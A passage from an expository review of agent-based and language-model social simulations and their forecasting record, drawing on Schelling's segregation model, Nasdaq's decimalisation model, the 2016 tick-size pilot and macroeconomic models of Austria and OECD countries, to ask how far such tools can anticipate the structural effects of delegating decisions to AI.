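# Agent-based and language-model social simulations as tools for foreseeing the structural effects of delegation to AI

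## What social simulations are and what an AI would ask of them

A social simulation is a computer program in which many simulated people, firms or software agents interact, so that a researcher can see how the whole group changes. Economists began building them in the late 1950s. A newer idea is to use them to find out what happens to a society that delegates more and more of its decisions to AI systems, and perhaps to let an AI system consult a simulation before it takes on a task.

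Suppose a town council asks an AI system to draft all its planning decisions and rank the applications by merit. Part of this already happens. PlanAssist, a tool Google DeepMind built with the UK government, carries out the routine checks on householder applications. Larter and Thacker (2026), writing for the company in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, report that it cut assessment times by up to 58%. Three councils piloted the tool, and twelve more planning authorities in England are due to get it (Blake, 2026, *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*). Human planners still make the discretionary judgments, which the imagined council would also hand to the AI.

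Suppose the system tends to rank applications slightly higher if they include a fluent statement. If one council uses it, a few residents lose out, some of them complain, and an officer who used to work in the next town notices that the refusals look odd. If nearly every council uses it, officers have no neighbouring town to compare with, applicants learn to submit fluent statements, and young planners no longer learn to weigh a case by hand. The council does the same thing in both cases, but its effect on society depends on how many others do it too. Miley (2026) notes in *We can’t afford to ignore AI when it comes to planning processes* that planning authorities outside England, in Honolulu, Los Angeles, Australia and Singapore, have also brought in AI tools to speed up approvals.

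Delegation here means that a person or organisation hands a task or decision to an AI system. A structural effect is a change in how a society, market or institution works that results from many acts together and may not be visible in any one of them. The planners' loss of skill would be a structural effect, but the resident not getting her loft conversion would not.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many harmless-looking delegations could add up to a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and less openly, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. AI that replaces this labour and thought weakens both kinds of influence. Competition pushes each firm or government to delegate as its rivals do, so the argument does not depend on AI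 systems seeking power or coordinating with each other. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique, replies that such accounts assume, openly or not, that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. Neither side offers a measurement, so a tool that could quantify the combined effect of many delegations would be useful.

### Actors, rules and runs

The older kind of social simulation is the agent-based model, a computer model in which many simulated actors follow written rules and interact, and the researcher observes the aggregate outcome. Axtell and Farmer (2025) describe the usual ingredients in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, a review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. The builder first creates a population of actors, each with its own data, such as an income or an address. Each actor also gets rules of behaviour, which can be as loose as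 "seek greater utility" or as tight as an instruction to cut prices by 5% when stock exceeds a target. The builder then adds an environment, such as a map, a network of contacts or an interest rate. At each time step, the program activates the actors in some order, they respond to what they find, and their data change. The next step starts from there. The builder typically writes no equation for the aggregate outcome.

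A run is one execution of the model from start to end. The same starting point and random seed (the number from which the computer generates its chance events) always give the same run, so a single run shows only that these rules and this start can produce this result. Researchers therefore run the model many times with different seeds and look at the spread of results. In some models, the results also depend on whether every actor moves once per period or chance lets some move twice, and Axtell and Farmer concede that there is hardly any data on which is more realistic.

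*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) puts all this into one formula. The present values of every actor's state (*x*) and of the model-wide variables (*y*) are a random draw from a probability distribution that depends on their past values, the actors' fixed attributes (*a*) and constant parameters (*θ*). In the paper's example, the economist Thomas Schelling's segregation model, *x* is where a person lives, *a* is the person's race and *θ* is how many neighbours of the same race the person insists on.

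Schelling's model is small enough to run with coins on a table, as he did. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) starts with 70 people in a line, 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order. Everyone counts the four nearest people on either side as neighbours and wants at least half of them to be of his own kind. At the start, 26 people are discontented. In order from left to right, each of them moves to the nearest spot that meets his demand, unless others' moves have already satisfied him. This makes eight previously content people discontented, so they get a turn too, and after that everyone is content.

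The line now consists of six solid blocks of between 6 and 16 people. The 70 people have 540 neighbours between them, and 440 of these (81.5%) are of the same kind, although nobody asked for more than half. Thirty people have no neighbour of the other kind. A line of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everybody, but the moves didn't produce one.

On Schelling's board of 13 by 16 squares, some left empty, the details of the result depend heavily on who moves first. When Schelling worked from the top left corner, two-thirds of the people ended up with no unlike neighbour. When he worked from the centre outwards, with the same starting positions, about 40% did, though both boards were plainly segregated. The share of like neighbours that people demand matters more. If they want about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, like neighbours outnumber unlike ones by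 less than 1.5 to 1; if they want half, by more than 4 to 1. Most of that increase happens between demands of roughly 35% and 50%, so a modeller who misjudges people's preferences by a few points in that range will predict a noticeably different level of segregation.

A conclusion is robust if it survives reasonable changes in how the model is built. The results for Schelling's model are mixed. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) compares 54 versions of the rules, all fair readings of the same idea, and finds that they fall into three classes. Only one class shows the surprisingly low threshold for segregation that made the model famous. The behavior of the other two seems pathological.

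Axtell and Farmer print a run of Schelling's model next to a map of Buffalo, New York, drawn from the 2010 census, and remark on the gross similarity. This is weak evidence about how real cities became segregated, since quite different causes can produce a similar map. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) says the model demonstrates that preferences alone could segregate a city, but leaves open whether they did. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a researcher's notebook entry, calls the model beautiful and irrelevant to how segregation arose in America. Schelling himself conceded that individual choice might rank only third among the causes, after organised discrimination and differences in income. The lasting result is that the outcome of many choices need not resemble what any of the choosers wanted, and the worry about delegation to AI has the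 same form.

### When a language model replaces the rules

In a language-model simulation, a large language model produces what each simulated actor says or does. The researcher gives the model a description of the person it is to play, called a persona, and an account of the situation, then treats its answer as the actor's move. The residents of Smallville, a simulated town, plan their days and talk to each other in this way. Researchers don't have to write a rule for how a planning officer reacts to a rude letter, but this also means they have no written rule to inspect.

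In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) changed only one thing in Schelling's model, run on a 20 by 20 grid: a language model read descriptions of one actor's neighbours and counted which were similar. Some of the smaller language models failed at even simple classification, or became unusable when they had to process several neighbours in a row. The larger ones passed, and the simulated city developed as it had before but took far more computing time. This is reassuring about counting, but it doesn't tell us much about the case people care about, in which the language model also decides whether the actor is unhappy and where to go.

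*SocioVerse2* (2026) places households played by a language model on real American census geography and measures separation on a scale from 0 (evenly mixed) to 1 (completely apart). For Black and white residents, the language-model version settles at 0.78, close to the real level, while two versions with written rules overshoot to 0.84 and 0.88. The households also give reasons. One white family weighs having fewer white neighbours than it would like against the area's safety. These reasons read well, but a language model would produce fluent explanations whether or not real families reason that way.

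### Fitting known data and predicting unknown data

*SocioVerse2* matched a pattern that was on record before anyone ran the simulation. The value of such a match depends on how the builders got it.

Most models contain numbers that the modeller has to choose. Calibration means setting these numbers so that the model's output matches known data. Some can be taken directly from records. If sellers typically cut the asking price of a flat by 5% after two months without a buyer, the modeller uses 5%. For numbers that nobody has measured, Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe a four-step procedure. The modeller tries many combinations of values, summarises each run in a few figures (such as average unemployment or the number of bankruptcies), calculates how far those are from the real figures, and keeps the closest combination or a range of good ones.

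On Schelling's board, this would mean adjusting the demand for like neighbours until the simulated city was as segregated as Buffalo. The match would be no evidence for the model, because the modeller had adjusted the demand to produce it. This is harder to see when a model has fifty adjustable numbers instead of one, and Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona warn that a complicated model with many parameters can easily fit a few broad regularities.

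An out-of-sample test compares the output with data that the builders did not use to build or calibrate the model. They might calibrate on Buffalo and test on Cleveland, or calibrate on one decade and test on the next. This is much better, but it still isn't foresight, because a modeller who already knows what happened in the later decade may unintentionally drop the versions that fail to reproduce it. Predictive validity is stricter. It is how well the output matches outcomes that the makers did not know when they ran the simulation. The distinction matters more with language models, because the outcome may have been in the model's training data even if the researchers kept the figures out of the persona. The cleanest evidence is a dated forecast made before the event.

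Economics does not yet have much evidence of that kind. Axtell and Farmer, who advocate the method, write that mainstream economics makes little use of it. They rank the models by ambition. The least ambitious only illustrate a mechanism, as Schelling's does, while others reproduce aggregate statistics. The most ambitious base the behaviour of individual households or firms on detailed data in order to recreate or predict economic events, and Axtell and Farmer judge this work to be at an early stage. They report successes in finance, including a better understanding of why turbulent market days cluster, and note that governments already routinely base epidemic-control decisions on such models.

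Axtell and Farmer also name an obstacle that bears on the council's question. Conventional economic models use totals such as national output, which statisticians publish. An agent-based model needs a starting state for every household and firm, and these data typically don't exist, so the modeller has to invent plausible states that add up to the published totals. If the invented states are inconsistent with each other, the simulated economy has to adjust during its first periods, which makes the forecast less accurate. The modeller has to repeat the whole process as the forecast drifts away from reality. Axtell and Farmer call this an open problem, and limited funding may be part of the reason. By their figures, the US National Weather Service spends $1.1 billion a year, while the National Science Foundation's economics programme has about $30 million.

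### Three questions an AI could put to a simulation

An AI system that considers the council's request might want to know several things, and they are not equally hard to find out.

The easiest question to state is what will happen, such as how many planning officers English councils will employ in ten years. We can check the forecast by counting the officers then. A model can get the number right without being right about causes, because extending a trend gives the right answer if the trend continues.

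A harder question is what would change if a rule or a widespread practice changed. Here the AI would ask how planning would differ if most councils let AI rank their applications. The answer is a conditional forecast, which predicts what would follow from a stated event or policy. The model has to get the causes right, because people may behave differently under the new practice than in any data from before it. The forecast is also harder to check, because we can observe what happens with the change or without it, but not both. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona recommend that a model first reproduce what happened under the policies actually in force, and only then vary the policy. That seems to me the least one should ask, but it is still indirect evidence.

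Comparing two policies can be easier in one respect than forecasting, because the dates of events may not matter. A model may reproduce how often recessions occur without being able to predict when the next one will start.

The hardest question an AI would ask of a simulation is what would change if one council delegated and everyone else did what they were going to do anyway. The simulation must then distinguish the effect of that one decision from the differences that chance produces between runs. Schelling observed that people who act alone often cannot alter the collective result and "can only affect their own positions within the overall results". There are exceptions, however. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* describes how the process in his model starts with a few discontented people whose early moves unsettle their new neighbours. One move may therefore set off a chain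 of others or do nothing, depending on details that no modeller of a real society would have.

An AI system can avoid part of this difficulty in a way a human adviser cannot. A planning consultant who turns down a town decides only for that town, but an AI system may receive nearly the same request from hundreds of councils, and its instances will tend to answer alike. It can therefore ask what would happen if every instance facing a similar request acted the same way, rather than if this one acted alone. Researchers have at least tried to use simulations to answer questions about widespread practices like this. Asking about all instances at once works only to the extent that they do act alike, and it leaves open what rival companies' systems will do when the council turns to them.

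The eight cases that follow range from a stock exchange in the late 1990s to an AI that projects the consequences of its own advice. Each is evidence only about the question it answered, so a model's good forecast is not evidence that it can predict what a single act would change.

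## Nasdaq's simulation of smaller price steps, 1998 to 2001

In 1998 the American stock market Nasdaq hired BiosGroup, a consultancy in Santa Fe, New Mexico, to build an agent-based model of its market. According to *Case Study*, a trade-press article by Rothfeder, the project began because Nasdaq's president, Alfred Berkeley, thought technology shares had become illogically expensive. The chairman, Michael Brown, a former finance chief at Microsoft, told him that Microsoft would hire the smartest people in the world to solve such a puzzle, and that he should call BiosGroup. The model never gave Berkeley a way to contain the bubble, which burst in 2000. But BiosGroup also used it for the work the project became known for, a study of what would happen when Nasdaq cut its smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to a cent.

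Traders call the smallest allowed price step the tick size. Investors on Nasdaq traded largely through dealers, or market makers, who post one price at which they will buy a share and a higher one at which they will sell. The gap between the best buying and selling prices is the spread, which dealers earn and small investors pay. With a tick of 6.25 cents, the quoted spread had to be at least 6.25 cents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, ordered the switch to decimal prices partly because it hoped dealers would undercut each other and make trading cheaper.

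Outkin, who helped to build the model, writes in *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* that when the work started, the team did not know whether or when it could compare its predictions with reality. The team presented findings at a conference in 2000. Nasdaq began switching to prices in cents on 12 March 2001, and by 9 April, according to the SEC's *Request for Comment on the Effects of Decimal Trading in Subpennies* (2001), all US stock markets were quoting in cents. BiosGroup had therefore made its conditional forecast before the rule changed.

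### One stock, its dealers and its investors

The simulated market trades a single stock. Its true value moves at random, and each investor receives a slightly wrong reading of it. Some investors buy when the price is below their reading and sell when it is above, while others mainly follow the recent price trend. The dealers see investors' orders, so they generally know more than the investors do. Another part of the program processes the orders under Nasdaq's rules. To study the new tick size, the researchers change only that setting and rerun the market.

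Nasdaq gave BiosGroup its audit trail, a confidential record of which dealer was behind each trade, so the team had the data on individual actors that Axtell and Farmer complain modellers lack. To calibrate the model, the team first made the simulated trade sizes, volumes and prices resemble the real ones, then used past quotes and trades to reconstruct how individual dealers behaved. In some cases, very simple rules explained much of the quoting. Outkin (2019) reports in a set of slides, *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, that the copied strategies had a precision of up to 60–70%.

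Other dealers in the model had to find their own strategies. Some used Q-learning, a method also used in research on algorithms that learn to set prices. A Q-learning dealer estimates how much profit each possible action brings in each situation, corrects the estimate after trying the action, and gradually favours the more profitable actions. When a dealer or investor went bankrupt, a newcomer took its place, and an evolutionary procedure determined the newcomer's type of strategy. Outkin explains that the team wanted to explore strategies that real traders had not yet discovered.

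One dealer in the simulation learned what spread to quote, and under many conditions it earned more than any other. It did badly when prices were very volatile or when it faced tough "parasites", BiosGroup's term for traders that undercut the best current price by a single tick and add little to the supply of shares.

### The six predictions

Outkin summarises the team's main predictions for the one-cent tick as follows:

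1. Price discovery, the process by which the market price comes to reflect what a stock is worth, would get worse.
2. Trading volume would rise, by anything from 15% to 600%.
3. The effect on investors' wealth would be unclear. Average wealth fell in some simulations, but the fall was not statistically significant.
4. Dealers' strategies would change abruptly, in what the team called phase transitions.
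5. Spreads might cluster on a few values more often.
6. Parasitic strategies might become more effective.

The people who made the predictions also wrote the published assessments of them. Darley and Outkin (2007) review the predictions one by one in *Validation*, a chapter of their book about the model. In later slides, Outkin claims that five of the six outcomes occurred but doesn't say which one failed.

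The failed prediction was almost certainly the rise in volume, which is missing from the list of confirmations in Outkin's paper. Nasdaq's own study of June 2001 found that volume had risen by 1% and the number of trades by about 5%, according to PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* (2001). An independent report by the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, shows a larger increase. In its *Securities Markets* (2005), average daily volume on Nasdaq rose from 1,752 million shares in 2000 to 1,923 million in 2001, or about 10%. Both increases in volume are below the predicted range. The collapse in share prices, which BiosGroup could hardly have foreseen, may have held volume down. But even a correct prediction would have been weak evidence for the simulation, because volume had risen by 64% between 1999 and 2000 with no change in Nasdaq's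 tick size.

The prediction about parasites was much more accurate, and GAO explains why with an example. Suppose an investor wants to buy 15,000 shares and openly bids $10.00. Another trader bids $10.01 for 100 shares and so buys from the next seller. If the price then looks likely to fall, the second trader can sell the 100 shares to the large investor at $10.00 and lose only a cent on each. Under the old tick size, the same trade would have risked at least 6.25 cents a share. Large investors told GAO that they had become reluctant to display their orders for this reason, and an SEC staff member agreed that traders were stepping ahead of orders more often.

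The average number of shares on display at Nasdaq's best prices fell from 13,974 to 4,539. Part of this fall occurred because the same orders were spread over 100 possible prices per dollar instead of 16. But Nasdaq also found that the number of shares on display within a fixed distance of the middle price fell by about 37%, which this spreading does not explain.

However, the economist Lawrence Harris had predicted in 1997, without BiosGroup's model, that smaller ticks would make stepping ahead cheaper and so lead traders to display fewer shares. The model's prediction about parasites was correct, but it added little to what a good economist could work out from traders' incentives.

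The first prediction is harder to judge because nobody knows a stock's true value in a real market. In the simulation, the researchers know it and can measure how far the price strays from it. Outkin's slides report that parasites increasingly interfered with price discovery as the tick shrank. For the real market, Outkin calls the supporting evidence strong but indirect. GAO found that hourly price changes in its sample of Nasdaq stocks became smaller, with the typical standard deviation falling from 0.97% to 0.75%. This is evidence against a much worse market, though prices can fluctuate less and still be far from the true value.

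Outkin finds "unambiguous support" for the predicted abrupt change in dealers' strategies. His team had already seen such a change in trading records from 1997, when Nasdaq cut the tick from an eighth to a sixteenth of a dollar, so they were partly extrapolating from that cut. Investment Executive reports a survey in which more than 75% of institutional traders said they had changed their strategies because of decimal prices, but these traders worked for investors and the prediction was about dealers.

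Nasdaq's dealers had faced accusations of collusion in the 1990s because of patterns in their spreads. The simulation produced clustered spreads although nobody had programmed its dealers to collude, which suggests a possible cause other than collusion. Outkin supports the forecast of clustering by citing Nasdaq's finding that quotes clustered after the switch. But prices can cluster on multiples of five cents without spreads doing so, and GAO found that the preference for such round prices weakened between 2001 and 2004.

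The prediction that the effects on wealth would be unclear would have been hard to refute. Outkin counts it as a success because some types of investor did not benefit, but most of the evidence in GAO's report points to a gain. Trading costs for large investors fell by between 30% and 53%, and 20 of the 23 institutional firms that GAO contacted said their costs had fallen or stayed the same. GAO adds that the fall in share prices may have contributed to the lower costs.

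None of the six predictions is about the average spread, the effect regulators cared about most. Nasdaq found that the spread fell by about half overall, and from 6.6 cents to 1.9 cents for the most actively traded stocks (Federal Register, 2001).

### Forecasting behaviour under a rule nobody has tried

The project made only one numerical prediction, and it failed. Its defenders can reply that numerical accuracy is the wrong test. A statistical forecast extends behaviour already on record, whereas BiosGroup's model could show kinds of behaviour that the new rule would make profitable. Berkeley valued it for this, telling Rothfeder that it "clarified for me which management issues are important to watch". A council thinking of handing its planning decisions to an AI could also use a list of things to watch, even one without percentages.

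The case for this kind of foresight rests on the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasters cannot safely judge a new policy with relationships estimated under the old one, because people adapt their behaviour to the policy. Nasdaq's audit trail might show that a certain dealer never stepped ahead of large orders. Perhaps he refrained because a failed attempt cost 6.25 cents a share. A model that copied his habit would have him refrain even when a failed attempt cost only one cent, and would fail to predict the change that the regulator needed to know about.

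Learning agents are meant to avoid this problem. The modeller assumes that dealers seek profit and lets the simulated dealers learn new habits under the new tick size. If stepping ahead has become profitable, they will learn to do it.

This helps, but the modeller now has to assume what dealers want, how they learn and which actions are open to them, and the audit trail contains less evidence about these than about past habits. Outkin reports 60–70% precision for strategies copied from real dealers, but nobody can calibrate a strategy in the same way if no real dealer has used it. The copied strategies therefore have the best supporting data, but they are also the most exposed to Lucas's objection.

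It is also unclear how much the learning contributed to the successful predictions. Outkin's slides compare simulations with few parasites and with many, which suggests that the researchers added at least some of the parasites themselves. Outkin writes in the slides that the project created many new strategies, but neither the slides nor Outkin's paper gives an example of one that the simulated dealers found first and real dealers later adopted. Outkin attributes the later popularity of high-frequency trading, in which computers trade at great speed, partly to decimal prices, but it was not among the six predictions.

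Real traders also did things that are hard to include in a list of possible actions. Investors used software to split large orders into small ones, and the average Nasdaq trade shrank from 808 shares in 1999 to 477 in 2004. Dealers who had earned their income from the spread began to charge commissions instead. Many quit, and the number of market makers fell from 491 in 2000 to 258 in 2004. Over the same years, New York Stock Exchange member firms' revenue from making markets in Nasdaq stocks fell from about $9 billion to $2.5 billion. GAO attributes part of this decline to falling share prices and electronic competition. Still, Outkin's slides list among the project's achievements a confirmation that market makers stay profitable after the change, but one firm told GAO that it had made no profit from market making in three years.

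Outkin acknowledges that after a rule change, people may withdraw, trade somewhere else, set up their own trading venue or try to influence the regulator. He asks whether anyone could list all the possibilities, but doesn't answer the question.

### The tick-size pilot of 2016

Fifteen years later, American regulators tried increasing the tick size for some stocks. Congress was concerned that one-cent ticks had left dealers with too little reason to trade the shares of small companies. The SEC ordered an experiment instead of relying on models. Its *Joint Industry Plans Order Approving the National Market System Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot* (2015) cites uncertainty about the effects of a different tick size as a reason. In October 2016, about 1,200 smaller stocks moved to a five-cent tick, while roughly 1,400 others stayed at one cent for comparison.

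Charles Collver, an economist at the SEC, built an agent-based model of this pilot to study how profitable market making would be. His code is public, on a page jackbenny39 posted as *A Zero-Intelligence Agent-Based Model of a Modern Limit Order Market*. "Zero-intelligence" means that the traders place their orders at random, within limits the modeller sets, and learn nothing. The standard version has one market maker, 38 other traders who post offers and 50 who accept them. The user can set the tick to one cent or five and can add a trader who steps ahead of other people's orders. This design is far simpler than BiosGroup's and avoids arbitrary assumptions about how traders learn, but its traders cannot discover a new strategy when the tick changes. The files are dated 2017, when the pilot was already running, so agreement with its results would not strictly be a forecast.

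Rindi and Werner (2017), in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, compared the eight weeks before the experiment's change with the eight weeks after it. The profits of those who supplied offers to trade rose by about 40%. The effective spread, which measures what investors actually pay to trade, widened by 46%, and the number of shares on display at the best prices rose by 275%. The last result fits the argument about parasites, since stepping ahead of an order now cost five cents, but having fewer possible prices would also have concentrated the orders by itself.

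Rindi and Werner tested the predictions of earlier mathematical models of trading, in which each trader chooses the best kind of order given what the others do. These models had mostly been right about spreads, displayed shares and profits. They had also predicted that volume would fall on average, but it did not change significantly relative to the comparison stocks. BiosGroup had also got volume wrong. One of the mathematical models correctly predicted that the effect would depend on a stock's initial spread. Quoted spreads more than doubled for stocks whose spreads had been five cents or less, and fell by 12% for those with spreads of ten cents or more. Barardehi, Dixon and colleagues (2022), in *When Does the Tick Size Help or Harm Market Quality*, later found that the pilot harmed trading in stocks with spreads below 9 cents and improved it in those with spreads above 15 cents.

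In the experiment, spreads also widened for the comparison stocks, by 21%, even though their tick size had not changed. Rindi and Werner suspect that some market makers left these stocks for the more lucrative ones in the pilot. If so, changing the tick size for the whole market could have different effects from changing it for only some stocks. They expect that spreads in the pilot stocks would have widened more if every stock had changed. BiosGroup's model has a single stock and Collver's has a single order book, so neither could have shown market makers moving between stocks. A trial that let a few councils delegate their planning decisions would have the same problem if planners could take jobs elsewhere.

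A simulation with many stocks could in principle compare the partial change with the complete one. Researchers have since built more detailed markets, but *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (2023), which presents one of them, describes such models as having largely remained "an academic novelty". The industry still asks for experiments. In its *Letter to the SEC on Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees* (April 2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, proposed a two-year trial of tick sizes on 60 heavily traded stocks, randomly divided into two groups. Dealers could move between those groups as well.

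## Forecasts of national output in Austria, the OECD countries and the United Kingdom

Statistics offices publish output and inflation figures every quarter, so researchers can test a simulated economy's forecasts dozens of times, whereas BiosGroup could test its forecasts for Nasdaq's new tick size only once. Much of the recent work builds on a model of Austria. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) call it the first agent-based model that can compete with standard models in forecasting totals such as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a given period.

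### One quarter in the simulated Austria

The model has one actor for every person and firm in Austria. The version that starts at the end of 2010 contains 4,729,215 people in the labour force, 4,130,385 people outside it, over half a million firms, the public bodies, one commercial bank and a central bank. The numbers of people and firms come from the census and business registers. Poledna and colleagues model trade between firms using input-output tables, which are official statistics on how much each industry buys from every other. The tables cover 64 industries, but the model leaves out two that produce almost nothing in Austria. The researchers then set the actors' starting accounts so that the simulated economy exactly reproduces Austria's total output and the size of each industry in the starting quarter.

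From there, each simulated quarter has five steps:

1. Firms and households forecast the economy's output and inflation. They all use the same rule, under which next quarter's value is a constant plus a fixed fraction of this quarter's value. Statisticians call this a one-lag autoregression, or AR(1). The actors re-estimate the constant and the fraction every quarter from the data so far.
2. The computer adds random shocks to these expectations and to exports, imports, government spending and the euro area's growth and inflation.
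3. Firms plan their prices and production from the expected growth and inflation. They ask the bank for loans, and in random order they pick workers from the applicants.
4. Firms produce, using fixed amounts of labour, equipment and materials for each unit of output. Customers then arrive in random order and are more likely to visit a firm that is cheap or large. If the firms they visit run out of stock, some customers keep part of their money.
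5. The program updates everyone's accounts, and every payment that leaves one account enters another. A firm that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, which costs its workers their wages and the bank its loan.

These steps allow trouble at some firms to spread to others. If exports fall, some firms are left with unsold goods. They produce less in the next quarter and lay off workers, who then buy less from other firms. Optimism can also be self-fulfilling. If firms expect growth of 0.5%, they plan for it and roughly achieve it unless they run short of workers, equipment or credit.

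A forecast covers twelve quarters. Poledna and colleagues run the model 500 times from the same start and average the results.

### How large the errors were

The researchers started the model from each of 39 quarters between early 2010 and autumn 2019 and compared its forecasts with what happened next. They did the same with four other models. The simplest was an AR(1), which predicts each series only from its own past and is the kind of rule the simulated firms use. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts eight series together, each from last quarter's values of all eight. A vector error correction model (VECM) does this too, but also assumes that some series, such as exports and output, cannot drift apart indefinitely. The fourth was a DSGE model, a type central banks commonly use, in which households and firms plan ahead optimally and understand how their economy works.

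The table shows the root mean squared error, in per cent, of forecasts of the level of Austrian GDP. This measure of typical error counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.97 |
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
| DSGE model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.78 |
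| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 4.06 | 5.83 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.06 |

After three years, the agent-based model's error is about half the VAR's, but with so few independent observations the difference is not statistically significant. Its error does not differ significantly from the AR(1)'s at any horizon either. The VECM, a statistical model with no households or firms, has the smallest error throughout.

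For quarterly inflation, the agent-based model and the AR(1) both had errors of 0.25 to 0.30 percentage points at every horizon. The agent-based model's error was significantly smaller than the AR(1)'s one year ahead, but only by 1.5%. The DSGE model did somewhat worse at most horizons.

An AR(1) is a simple benchmark with no trade, taxes or banks. From any starting point it predicts a smooth return to average growth, so it can't forecast a recession. In calm years, though, that prediction is often good, and Poledna and colleagues call such models hard to beat. If a simulation only ties with an AR(1), its millions of simulated actors have added nothing measurable to the forecast of total output. A tie is also less surprising than it seems, because the simulated firms forecast with the same kind of rule and produce largely what they forecast, so in quiet times the whole simulation ought to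 behave much like the rule.

The model forecast some components of output less accurately than statistical models did. Its errors for investment were 4% to 7% larger than the AR(1)'s, and its error for household consumption one quarter ahead was 16% larger. For the output of the real estate sector after three years, its error was almost four times that of a VAR. Poledna and colleagues attribute this to the way statisticians estimate the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, an amount that no simulated actor decides.

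The researchers also ran conditional forecasts, in which they gave the models the true future path of exports, imports and government spending. The agent-based model's error in forecasting GDP three years ahead fell from about 3% to 1.3%. Much of the uncertainty about Austria's output evidently came from outside the simulated economy.

All of these forecasts were made retrospectively. Poledna and colleagues used the final, revised statistics instead of those available at the time, and Austria's input-output tables appear four to five years late, so a forecaster in 2012 could not have run the model in this form. The exercise is an out-of-sample test, but not a test of predictive validity in the strict sense.

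The only dated forecast is from April 2020, when the team predicted that a lockdown until mid-May would reduce Austria's 2020 output by slightly more than 6%. The actual fall was 6.6%. This is impressive for a forecast made so early, though the scenario did not include Austria's second lockdown in November. The forecast also relied partly on sources outside the model, because the team took the size of the initial shocks from Austrian unemployment records and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics.

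### The same test in 38 countries

A model could do well or badly by chance in one small economy like Austria. Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, built a successor and tested it on all 38 members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries. They added a housing market, several banks that can fail, and households whose members differ in age, income and wealth. To keep the computing manageable, they grouped the economy into 18 industries and used each simulated actor to represent 1,000 real ones.

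The Austrian model's parameters come from statistics and accounting rules or are estimated directly from time series. Wiese and colleagues instead calibrated seven parameters, most of them about how firms set production targets, for each country on data from 1990 to early 2013. They ran the model with many combinations of values and trained a neural network on the results to infer which values probably produced a given economic history. They then made three-year forecasts from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017.

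In 33 of the 38 countries, the new model had lower errors than the Austrian-type model for all five variables: GDP, inflation, household consumption, government consumption and investment. Across all countries, the new model's error in forecasting GDP three years ahead was 50% to 62% below that of an AR(1) model, depending on the calibration method. The Austrian-type model did worse than the AR(1) on GDP, by 3% at one quarter and 10% at three years, and on household consumption, by up to 22%. It beat the AR(1) on investment by about 30%.

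The researchers also calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data under one model divided by their probability under another, so a value above one favours the first. It penalises a model for having extra adjustable numbers, because it averages over all the values they might have taken. About 65% of the 760 comparisons, which covered 38 countries and 20 starting dates, favoured the new model. That is a clear majority, but much less one-sided than 33 countries out of 38.

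Part of the gap may come from how Wiese and colleagues measure errors. Poledna and colleagues average 500 runs and compare the average with reality, while Wiese and colleagues score each of 1,000 runs separately and take the median score. The second method favors a model whose runs vary little over one with noisier runs, even if their averages are equally accurate. Wiese and colleagues also chose the seven open numbers because these seemed to improve the forecasts most. If they judged this on the test years, some information from those years entered the model.

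In forecasts for Austria from early 2015 to early 2018, the new model predicted household consumption well, but every model, old or new, failed to predict the path of investment. This failure matters for studying delegation to AI because firms' decisions to build and buy equipment are among the first things that widespread delegation would change.

Three of the seven calibrated numbers are switches that determine whether a firm considers its own sales prospects, the demand for its own goods and its own costs, or only the forecasts for its industry and the economy. In all 38 countries, the best setting was to turn all three off. The forecasts of national totals were therefore better when firms ignored part of what made them different, even though the usual argument for agent-based models is that differences between actors matter.

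### Central banks and newer results

The Bank of Canada has made its own version of the Austrian model, called CANVAS, and uses it to analyse monetary policy, according to *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025), a paper whose authors include staff of the Bank of Italy and the Bank of England. CANVAS introduced the switches that Wiese and colleagues' calibration turned off. The two findings need not conflict, because that calibration ended in 2013, and a firm's own costs probably matter more for its prices in an inflation surge like that of 2021 to 2023. Researchers have also applied the Austrian model to that surge.

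BeforeIT is free software that runs the Austrian model with 8 million actors about 43 times as fast as the original code. It comes with starting data for all 27 EU countries and a procedure for testing any variant of the model against an autoregression in each country. Its open code lets other people check the forecasts. Until now, several of the most advanced versions of the model, including the Bank of Canada's, have been closed to outsiders.

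Forecasts may not need all of this detail. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) describes a much smaller model, which simulates about 2,000 workers on a desktop computer and takes its economic structure from a single input-output table. Firms start up where customers can't get what they want and close when they run out of money, until the simulated economy resembles the table. The researcher then runs the model for twelve more simulated months and measures the growth rate.

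Jaraiz's model missed Austria's annual growth by an average of 1.22 percentage points from 2011 to 2019. Jaraiz highlights an average error of 0.42 points for five "non-crisis" years, slightly smaller than that of Austria's leading forecasting institute, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which years will be free of crises. The same model overestimated German growth by an average of 3.7 points a year and French growth by 2.8, which is more than those economies usually grow. The Austrian results alone would make the method look far more reliable than it is.

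### The British lockdown forecast of May 2020

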